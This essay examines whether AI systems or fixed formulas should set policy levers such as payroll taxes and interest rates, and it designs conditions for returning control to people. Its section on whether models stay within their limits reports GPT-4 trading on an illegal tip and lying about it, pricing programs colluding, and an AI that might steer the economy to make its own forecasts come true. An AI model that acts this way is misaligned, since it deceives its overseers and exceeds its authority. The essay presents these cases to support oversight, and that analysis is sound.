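The first experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score it receives. In *The AI Economist* (2021), Zheng, Trott and colleagues trained simulated workers and a tax planner at the same time, so that each adapted to the other. In very simple economies, the planner arrived at the tax that economic theory recommends. In more complex ones, it achieved higher welfare and a better balance between equality and output than the comparison taxes, even though the workers had learned to game the tax system. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), states that its researchers "do not endorse" using their learned policies in the real world.

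A later result supports that warning. In a simulated economy with 1,000 households, Mi and colleagues (2025) trained a tax planner that raised output per person to about four times its level under the standard theoretical optimum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports a nineteenfold improvement over the 2022 US federal income tax. No change to income tax could make a real country that much richer, so the planner was probably exploiting some peculiarity of the simulation.

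A learned interest-rate rule has also beaten a fixed one in simulation, though only narrowly. Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, fitted a simple model to 70 years of American data and let several learning methods raise, lower or hold the interest rate each quarter. They scored each method by its loss, which grows as the economy moves away from the central bank's targets:

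loss = (inflation − 2)² + 0.5 × (unemployment − 4.5)² + 0.1 × (change in interest rate)²

The best learned rule had an average loss of 11.3, compared with 12.4 for the Taylor rule. Results varied so much between simulated runs that the gap could be due to chance. Never changing the interest rate gave a loss of 12.9, only slightly worse, which suggests that interest rates have little effect in the fitted model. Wang and colleagues trained and tested every rule in the same model, so they could not tell how well any rule would work if the economy changed.

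### Language models as policymakers

Since 2025, researchers have given similar jobs to large language models, whose training text includes a good deal of economics. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model set income-tax brackets for a simulated population and raised its welfare 93 per cent above the baseline. A tax schedule based on the work of the economist Emmanuel Saez raised it by 114 per cent, but that calculation had the advantage of starting from the language model's own answer. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports the opposite ranking, with a language model ahead of Saez's method and two other tax systems. The rankings probably differ because the simulated people behave differently. Saez's formula is exact only when everyone responds to taxes in a fully rational way.

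Researchers have also tested whether language models can reproduce the Federal Reserve's decisions. In *FedSight AI*, Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a simulated committee whose decisions matched the Fed's 93.75 per cent of the time for 2023 and 2024, equivalent to 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings.

*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) covers 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026. Each of twelve agents received the biography of a real committee member and the economic data available at the time. The agents discussed the economy, stated their preferred interest rates and voted on the chair's proposal. The table shows each method's average distance from the Fed's actual rate, in percentage points.

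| Method | All 218 meetings | 74 meetings where the Fed changed its rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Same opinions, combined without discussion | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Assume no change | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Taylor rule | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The simulated committee predicted the Fed's decisions far better than the Taylor rule did, but that doesn't make it a better policymaker. It scored well when it matched the Fed, including in 2021, when interest-rate rules pointed to raising rates earlier than the Fed did. It also started each meeting from the actual previous rate, so its mistakes could not build up from one meeting to the next.

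Memorisation probably doesn't explain the result, although the language model gave the correct change for 97 per cent of the meetings when Kazinnik and Sinclair asked it directly what the Fed had decided. The simulated committee's average error was 0.09 percentage points for the 22 meetings after the model's training data ended, almost the same as the 0.08 for earlier meetings. Several of the committee's largest errors were also at famous meetings whose outcomes the model had given correctly when asked directly.

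Forecasts made in advance are a harder test. An early version of the simulated committee predicted a rate cut in April 2026 and a rise in June, but the Fed held its rate both times. The finished version gets both decisions right, but the researchers ran it after the Fed had made them. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (*ChatMacro*, 2026) found a similar gap when they asked ChatGPT to forecast American inflation. It matched standard methods when forecasting past inflation as if the outcome were unknown, but its real forecasts were "largely inaccurate and stale".

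### Tests with an unfamiliar shock

Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, tested a model whose training data ended in September 2021, before the worst of Britain's inflation. They gave it price information and asked it the questions in a Bank of England household survey. Its answers followed the survey's overall results, so it could respond sensibly to a surge that wasn't in its training data. But estimating what households think is much easier than choosing an interest rate.

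A closer test is unfinished, with its results tables still marked "TBD". In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) plan to train a small language model to set policy in six simulated economies, then test it on pandemic scenarios left out of that training. Even a good result would be hard to interpret, because the model's general training data probably included text about the pandemic.

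The simulated Fed's later meetings include an unfamiliar shock, the rise in oil prices after the Iran war began in 2026. But the real Fed kept its rate unchanged that April and June, so an agent that did nothing would have scored perfectly. None of these studies shows an AI system choosing good policy in a crisis absent from its training.

### Six questions for three levers

Danielsson and Uthemann suggest six questions for deciding whether AI suits a task in financial regulation. The table uses their ratings for fraud screening and the rescue of a large bank, and applies the same questions to a payroll-tax rate, which they do not discuss.

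| Question | Fraud screening | Payroll-tax rate | Rescue of a large bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there enough data? | Ample | About a dozen American recessions since 1945 | Very few cases |
| Do the rules stay the same? | Yes, mostly | The law does, but people's responses change | No |
| Is the objective clear? | Yes | Only if lawmakers rank jobs, inflation and debt | No, it is complex |
| Can one authority decide alone? | Yes | Only if the legislature delegates the power | No, several must agree |
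| Is it clear who is responsible? | Mostly | Yes, if the law names someone | Often not |
| How bad is a mistake? | Small | Large, but partly reversible | Severe |

AI is best suited to fraud screening, as long as it only chooses which cases an official should examine. The "small" rating applies to the financial system as a whole, but a mistake can ruin the person accused, as happened in Michigan.

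With the payroll tax, the hardest question is what objective to give the AI system. Dubey and colleagues tested their scoring system by choosing the policy actions themselves. In a simulated recession, the loss was 216 for doing nothing, 219 for a small interest-rate cut and 248 for a larger one. They suspect that the score covered too short a period to include the benefits of a cut. An AI system trained on that score would learn to do nothing in a recession. In another scenario, whether raising rates helped or hurt depended on the size of the increase and on how heavily the score weighted inflation.

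If lawmakers leave the objective vague, an AI system's own preferences can also influence how it sets the lever. Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, asked leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to judge economic policies that differed in several ways at once. Most of the models strongly favoured high growth, low unemployment and low inequality. Those are reasonable aims, but voters disagree about how much inflation or debt to accept in exchange for them.

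Even an objective that looks clear may leave out something people take for granted. In the early 1980s an AI program called EURISKO won a naval war game partly by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that nobody has to tell a human admiral not to sink their own ships.

A bank rescue fails almost all the tests. Governments often change the law during a crisis, as Switzerland did when Credit Suisse collapsed. Ministers then take charge, because only they have the authority to put large sums of public money at risk or decide who bears the losses. They may not know what they are willing to sacrifice until the crisis comes, so they can't write it down for an AI system beforehand.

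### Why AI may know least in a crisis

Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, uses the term "wrong way risk" for AI having the least knowledge when people need it most. The typical rich country has a systemic banking crisis one year in 43, so forty years of records may contain only one crisis. Crises have common causes, such as heavy borrowing and a rush for cash, but a rescue depends on details that differ each time. In 2008 the crucial details were how banks had packaged risky mortgages and which parts they had kept, and regulators understood their importance only afterwards.

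Banks also behave differently under stress. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that banks pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and try only to survive on the other. A model that always predicted that banks would keep lending would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but would miss the crisis, when the government needed it. Its record might persuade officials to trust it to manage a rescue.

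The simulated Fed gives the argument some support. Its worst miss came in March 2020, when the real Fed made an emergency cut of a full percentage point and the simulation's rate was 0.66 points too high. Its average error was 0.23 points during the rapid rate rises of 2022 and 2023, compared with 0.04 in the quiet years from 2010 to 2015. But it chose the right direction at every meeting during the pandemic, including March 2020, when it cut the rate by too little.

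People have little experience of crises either, and Danielsson and Uthemann accept that human officials struggle with them for the same reasons. They trust a group of officials more because its members can share confidential information, reconsider their goals and borrow ideas from unrelated problems. For example, in 1992 Sweden split failing banks into a good bank and a bad one, an approach other countries later copied. Whether AI can do these things is much less clear now than when they wrote.

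### The case for letting AI decide

Danielsson and Uthemann wrote in January 2024 that AI "merely matches patterns". Models have since become much better at reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Danielsson cites a Google system that took two days on a question about drug-resistant bacteria that Imperial College researchers had studied for years, and offered five valid hypotheses, one of them new. Most of the policy experiments used much weaker models than today's best, so those models' failures may be weak evidence of what current systems can do.

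Speed is another advantage. In January 2025 the Bank of Canada estimated that a 25 per cent American tariff would reduce Canada's output by 6 per cent. The Chinese model DeepSeek built its own economic model in 12 seconds and estimated a 4 per cent reduction, with a range from 1 to 8. Officials in a fast crisis could compare many options in the time they now need to prepare one, though this example doesn't show which estimate was better. Officials may need that speed if AI investors can shorten a slow run to minutes.

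The fairest comparison for an AI system is with the fixed formulas governments use now, which can't allow for circumstances they weren't designed for. In 2021 Britain's triple lock made no allowance for the distorted earnings figure. A current language model could have identified the distortion from the statisticians' explanation, but ministers recognized it too and acted before the increase took effect. AI would help more where lawmakers see a problem and fail to act, as when Congress let the payroll tax cut expire at the end of 2012. A system allowed to adjust the tax rate within a narrow band could have kept part of the cut going without a vote.

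This is a good argument for testing AI on levers like the payroll tax, where lawmakers can limit each change and reverse it later. It is much weaker for bank rescues, because spending public money on the wrong bank may be impossible to undo, and faster analysis doesn't settle who should bear the losses.

### Whether models stay within their limits

A legal band is useful only if the AI system stays within it. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which researchers told GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal share tip. GPT-4 traded on the tip and lied about doing so. They also cite Calvano and colleagues (2020), who found that pricing programs told to maximize profit quickly learned to keep prices high together.

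Newer models still sometimes go beyond their instructions. If testers tell a model that it is working in a simulation but have connected it to real systems by mistake, a reckless model may ignore signs that the systems are real and carry on. An AI system that had practised setting taxes in simulated economies might likewise treat a real decision as another test.

The risk depends on the model and on how many decisions it makes. A model that broke its limits in 1 per cent of decisions would do so about once every eight years if it set a tax rate each month, but 10,000 times a year if it handled a million fraud cases a year.

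A system that sets a tax rate is easier to limit than an agent that can use computers and the internet, because it only has to produce a number. Ordinary software can reject any number outside the legal band, as Dubey and colleagues do in their simulator. The system could still choose a bad rate within the band. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that a system that both makes forecasts and controls part of the economy might steer the economy to make its forecasts come true, and it could do this using only legal rates. Denying the system access to the data that officials use to judge it would remove one opportunity to cheat.

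Outsiders could also influence an AI system through what it reads. Kazinnik and Sinclair told their simulated committee that the president was publicly demanding a rate cut of 1 percentage point. The message contained no economic information, but the committee set a rate about 0.1 points lower than when the chair alone was pressured in private. A demand for a rise had a similar effect in the other direction. Public pressure may also sway real officials, but it can't change the output of a fixed formula.

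### What pre-commitment loses

A fixed formula lets people plan, because they can calculate what the government will do. An AI system that is free to choose weakens that benefit even if it chooses well. Suppose that in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, the government lets an AI system decide whether to build a levee and tells it to minimize society's losses. Once a family has built a house there, the system will choose the levee, because it costs less than a flood. The family can predict this, so the system's better judgement does not stop them from building.

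Suppose instead that the family cannot tell what the system will do. With the numbers used earlier, building gains the family 10 if there is a levee and loses it 20 if there is not. If p is the chance that the system chooses the levee, the family's expected gain from building is:

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

The family builds if p is above two thirds. A fixed ban makes p zero and keeps the family on high ground. The government could instruct the AI system never to build a levee, but that instruction would be a fixed rule, and the AI would add nothing.

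Predictability matters less for recession payments, since their main purpose is to deliver help quickly. A legal range also preserves some predictability. If the payroll tax must stay between 4 and 7 per cent, a worker earning $900 a week knows that the tax will be between $36 and $63. But employers still can't tell whether waiting a month to hire someone would save them money.

The government could publish a frozen copy of the model for people to test. That would help, but nobody could try every combination of data and wording, and firms could search for inputs that produced the result they wanted. The rule might also change without a vote, because a developer can retire a model and its replacement may set a different rate from the same data.

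An AI system's instructions affect its decisions as much as the model does. Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated four meetings between July and December 2026, with rising unemployment and persistent inflation, for two versions of their committee. They replaced four of the twelve members with people known for fighting inflation in one version, and with people more inclined to cut rates in the other. The economic data were the same, but by December the two committees' rates were 1.68 percentage points apart. Lawmakers who let an AI system set a policy lever would therefore have to approve its instructions as carefully as they would a formula, even though they couldn't calculate what those instructions would do.

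## Conditions for returning control to people

Lawmakers who leave a policy decision to a fixed formula or an AI system can set a return condition in advance, under which the decision goes back to people. For example, a law might suspend a formula if unemployment rises above its highest recorded level, and require a named board to decide what happens next. Software should check the condition where possible, because the officials who need to take over may not yet know that anything is wrong.

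### Seven conditions and what they miss

| Condition | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Input outside its historical range | Shocks and measurement faults without precedent | Wrong inputs that look normal |
| Indicators that disagree | A distortion in one indicator | A distortion that affects both |
| Missing or heavily revised data | Gaps and unreliable figures | Revisions that come after the decision |
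| Spending or size cap | Totals that get out of hand, whatever the cause | Harm below the cap |
| Results that depart from forecast | A rule that fails in practice | Mistakes in the forecast itself |
| Surge of appeals | Wrong decisions about individuals | People who never appeal |
| Expiry date | Faults nobody thought to check for | Damage before the date |

A range check set at 6 per cent would have stopped Britain's triple lock in 2021, when earnings growth was 8.3 per cent. It would not have caught the error in Malawi's drought insurance, because the rainfall data were right but the assumed type of maize was wrong.

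Indicators often disagree for harmless reasons. In November 2026, American payrolls and the unemployment rate both fell, although unemployment normally rises when payrolls fall. A condition that returns control to people when indicators disagree should therefore require a large disagreement, such as a loss of 300,000 jobs over three months while unemployment is falling.

Missing data are easy to detect, but revisions usually arrive after the government has spent the money. A rule can use the size of past revisions instead of waiting for new ones. In July 2024, the Sahm rule's indicator crossed its threshold by only 0.03 percentage points. If revisions typically moved the indicator by 0.05 points, the law could require an official to confirm a result that close to the threshold.

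A cap on the number of cases would have stopped Robodebt. Officials had been investigating about 20,000 files a year, so a limit of 40,000 would have halted the scheme long before it had raised debts against 99,404 people by averaging their income. A spending cap would not have stopped it, because the scheme was meant to bring money in.

A forecast is useful as a check only if the agency writes it down beforehand. If an agency expects to withdraw 5 per cent of its debt demands and has to withdraw 30 per cent, something is wrong with the rule, but the evidence can take months to arrive.

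The number of appeals can also understate a problem. Only about 40 per cent of people made contact in the Robodebt pilots, and those who stay silent may be the least able to object. The share of appeals that succeed is more informative, but an agency should also check a random sample of people who did not reply.

An expiry date forces a new decision about a rule even if every other check has missed a fault in it. But the date can fall at a bad moment, as it did when the American payroll tax cut lapsed at the end of 2012.

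Adding more conditions also produces more false alarms. Suppose a rule has six monthly checks, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any month. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.99⁷² = 52 per cent

Officials who investigate a false alarm every other year can take each one seriously. If the thresholds were looser, they might face one every month and would probably start approving the results without checking them.

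### What happens while people decide

The law must also state what happens between the alarm and the decision. The government can keep applying the rule, freeze the last result, or return to what it did before the rule existed.

For a benefit payment, the safest default is usually to keep paying, up to a cap, because wrongly stopping a payment generally does more harm than overpaying for a few weeks.

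The government should freeze a debt demand, along with any interest and penalties. A 30-day pause on the false Robodebt demand of $6,793.80 calculated earlier would have cost the government about $28, assuming interest of 5 per cent a year. Continuing to pursue the debt would have left the person trying to pay money they didn't owe.

Freezing the last result is a poor choice if that result may be wrong. Suppose an AI system sets the payroll tax within a legal range and officials suspect that someone has tampered with the system. They should revert to a rate or a fixed formula written into the law, since the tampering may have affected the system's latest rate. Reverting is possible only if the old arrangement still works, and an agency that has dismissed its caseworkers can't go back to deciding cases by hand.

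The default should also work against the deciding body if it delays. If a benefit continues until officials answer, they have a reason to answer quickly. If a debt demand lapses when the agency doesn't answer within 60 days, the agency can't leave someone in doubt for years.

### A household payment in April 2020

The following design, with amounts invented here, adds return conditions to a fixed formula much like Dynan and Elmendorf's:

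- **Start:** payments begin when unemployment is at least half a point above its level three months earlier, which becomes the base rate.
- **Amount:** each household receives $125 a month for every point by which unemployment exceeds the base rate.
- **Cap:** no household receives more than $1,000 a month.
- **Range check:** a payments board takes over if unemployment is outside the range of 2.5 to 10.8 per cent, the lowest and highest monthly rates between 1948 and 2019.
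- **Deadline:** the board has 14 days to set the payment anywhere from zero to the cap. If it doesn't answer, the formula's amount goes out, up to the cap.
- **Expiry:** the rule lapses after six monthly payments unless Congress renews it.

The board would sit in the Treasury, because under *Bowsher v. Synar* an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law. Payments go out at the start of the second month after the month the unemployment figure covers. The table applies the rule to the unemployment rates as first published in 2020 and assumes that the board accepts the formula's amount each time.

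| Payment | Unemployment rate used (%) | Formula | After the cap | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 4.4 (March) | $112.50 | $112.50 | Formula |
| June | 14.7 (April) | $1,400.00 | $1,000.00 | Board |
| July | 13.3 (May) | $1,225.00 | $1,000.00 | Board |
| August | 11.1 (June) | $950.00 | $950.00 | Board |
| September | 10.2 (July) | $837.50 | $837.50 | Formula |
| October | 8.4 (August) | $612.50 | $612.50 | Formula |

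With 130 million households, the six payments cost about $587 billion. The cap saves $81 billion, all of it on the June and July payments, which are based on the very high unemployment of April and May. Without the relief that Congress passed, unemployment would probably have been higher and the payments larger.

April's rate came out on 8 May, so the board would have had until 22 May to answer, more than a week before the June payment. It would have found that the figure was real and, if anything, too low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warned that the true rate might be almost 5 percentage points higher, because interviewers had recorded many people as employed but absent when their workplaces had closed.

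If the 14.7 figure was correct, a board that failed to answer would have done no harm under this default. If the law had frozen payments instead, households would have received $112.50 in June, and if it had suspended payments, they would have received nothing. If 14.7 had been a typing error for 4.7, the right payment would have been $150, and a silent board would have let $110 billion go out by mistake. Fourteen days is long enough for the board to check the figure with the statisticians.

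The design performs worst in April. It pays nothing that month and only $112.50 at the start of May, because the March survey covered a week when most workplaces were still open. Better evidence was available by 2 April, when the Labor Department reported 6.6 million new unemployment claims in one week. The record before the pandemic was 695,000. A second condition that compared the survey with the claims would have brought in the board on 3 April, when the March unemployment rate came out. By 17 April the board could have raised the May payment to $1,000.

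The expiry date would also have caused trouble, because the rule would have lapsed after the October payment and Congress was deadlocked over further relief from the summer until late December. Without renewal, each household would have lost $550 in November and $425 in December. A better version of the rule would pay half the formula's amount for three more months while Congress decides.

### How well people check automated decisions

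In many experiments, people accept a computer's wrong advice even when they could have recognized the error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flying task with accurate instruments. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, its users responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, its users followed it in about two thirds of cases, although their instruments contradicted it.

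Experience gives people some protection against wrong automated suggestions, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

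People do not always over-rely on algorithms. In experiments in the Netherlands, including one with civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*) found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert.

People also override good advice, so a human check can make a good system less accurate. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better.

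Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that most people can't do the checking these policies expect of them. The policies may then make matters worse, because an agency can use an official's sign-off to justify a faulty algorithm, then blame that official when something goes wrong. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public should be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead.

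In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts much of this evidence but is more hopeful about oversight. He argues that democracies already expect officials to fail, and guard against it with limited terms, collective decisions and courts. Governments could design AI oversight on the same assumption. Green also wants to rely more on institutions, so the two disagree less than it seems. Neither proposal solves the problem of reviewers having too many files.

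One solution is to give people fewer cases and choose them better. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 80,000 women, AI software scored each breast scan for risk. Two radiologists read the riskiest scans and one read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 that screening with the software cut the reading workload by 44 per cent and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 in the comparison group. Most scans could be left to one radiologist because the software was good at identifying the risky ones.

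These studies mostly concern people who check a stream of individual cases, not boards that take over a policy decision after an alarm. Such a board knows that something unusual has happened, which should make it less likely to accept the computer's answer out of habit, but this effect is untested.

### The dispute over staff cuts

Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called routine human review "untenable" at a conference in October 2026 because "we just don't have the resources anymore", according to Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal access and a minimal role, on a well-analysed network that the department monitors continuously. Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection, however, wanted to keep people involved because of the security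 threat from AI.

Rojas is right that an agency with too few staff can't check everything properly, and that a rushed signature on every file may be worse than none. But the proposed safeguards mainly address computer security. Limiting an agent's access keeps it out of systems it shouldn't touch, but doesn't stop it from misapplying a benefit rule to files it is allowed to handle. Staff cuts also remove the people who would have to take over when monitoring finds a fault.

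### Time, skill, information and authority

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 automatic decisions a month and sends 2 per cent of them to staff, who spend half an hour on each. The reviews take 1,000 hours a month, which requires about seven full-time staff. If a shock raises the share to 30 per cent, the agency needs 107 staff. Green has pointed out that overseers often have many cases and little time, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Green*. An agency therefore needs either reserve staff for a surge or a default outcome that is safe for people while they wait.

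Reviewers also need to stay in practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one growth in 28 per cent of examinations before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop. An agency can reduce the risk of reviewers losing skill by having them decide some ordinary cases without first seeing the computer's answer.

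Reviewers need the original evidence as well as the result. A Robodebt reviewer, for example, would have needed fortnightly payslips to see that an averaged income was wrong. For an AI system, reviewers should also know which model and instructions produced the decision, and whether either has changed recently.

Finally, reviewers must have the power to change the result. The Australian officials examined each jobseeker's file before their payments were cancelled, but considered only what the old law required. Reviewers' power is also weak if they must write a page to overrule the computer but can agree with one click, because busy staff will then agree.

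### Utah's staged prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a way to reduce human review gradually. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and similar treatments to adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it has three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
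2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day.
3. From then on, physicians review a weekly sample.

The system can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and it doesn't handle severe acne or prescribe pills. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

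An earlier Utah pilot lets AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals before they go to the pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards, then 5 to 10 per cent a month. The agreement also sends a case to a physician if the records conflict, for example because a pharmacy database shows a newer dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. The state can end the pilot at any time.

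Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases in the first five months, and that physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. This means physicians disagreed with six or seven recommended renewals in every 100 requests. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the result shows why it was sensible for physicians to check renewals before they were issued. The state has started an independent review.

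Doctronic moves from one stage to the next based on the number of patients. The agreement requires the company to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set a minimum rate for loosening supervision. A minimum rate would be a better test than a patient count. A rule for moving back a stage would also help, for instance when the company replaces its model or the list of medicines changes.

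Utah also left out its Medical Licensing Board, which had relevant expertise. The board wrote in April 2026 that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. But only the state's AI office and the company could end the pilot. Nolla consulted the board before its own launch.

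Utah is now drafting a permanent law. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the 24 November draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed clinician evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. The later stages of both pilots do not meet that definition, because physicians check prescriptions only after they have gone out. These checks can still reveal patterns of mistakes and protect future patients.

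### Why a good record can mislead

Staged review gives reasonable evidence about common mistakes. If physicians check 100 prescriptions and find no serious error, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 per cent. After 500 prescriptions with no serious error, that limit falls to 0.6 per cent. But an error that harms one patient in 1,000 has only a 10 per cent chance of appearing among the first 100.

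Even these limits hold only if future cases resemble past ones. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a common acne cream, but the system's outdated list of approved treatments still includes it. Thousands of good prescriptions before the recall don't show how quickly anyone will notice the error.

The problem is worse for economic policy, where the shocks that matter are rare. If a banking crisis comes on average one year in 43, an AI system that manages some part of the financial system for ten years has a 79 per cent chance of never meeting one:

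(42 ÷ 43)¹⁰ = 0.79

After a decade without a crisis, an automatic system could have a perfect record that contains no evidence of how it performs in one. Officials might then loosen supervision just before they need it, and those hired during that decade would never have taken over from the system.

Agencies can gather some of the missing evidence through drills. They can give a system impossible data, or withhold data, and see whether it returns control to people. They can also replay the data from March 2020 without telling reviewers which figures are false. Airports already do something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that security staff check. Drills can show whether the alarm works, whether the named official answers the phone and whether the old procedure still works, but they can't reproduce a shock that nobody has imagined.

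### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, developers must design any AI system classified as high-risk so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

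That covers most of what reviewers need except time, since the Act doesn't limit how many cases one person may oversee. Awareness of over-reliance is also a modest safeguard, because the experiments provide little evidence that warnings prevent it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that took effect on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as machinery (Leaseurope).

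Even then, the duty won't apply to fixed formulas such as Robodebt's, which are not AI under the Act. It also won't automatically cover an AI system that sets a payroll tax or an interest rate, because neither use is on the Act's high-risk list. A government that delegated one of those decisions would have to write the conditions for returning control to people into its own law.
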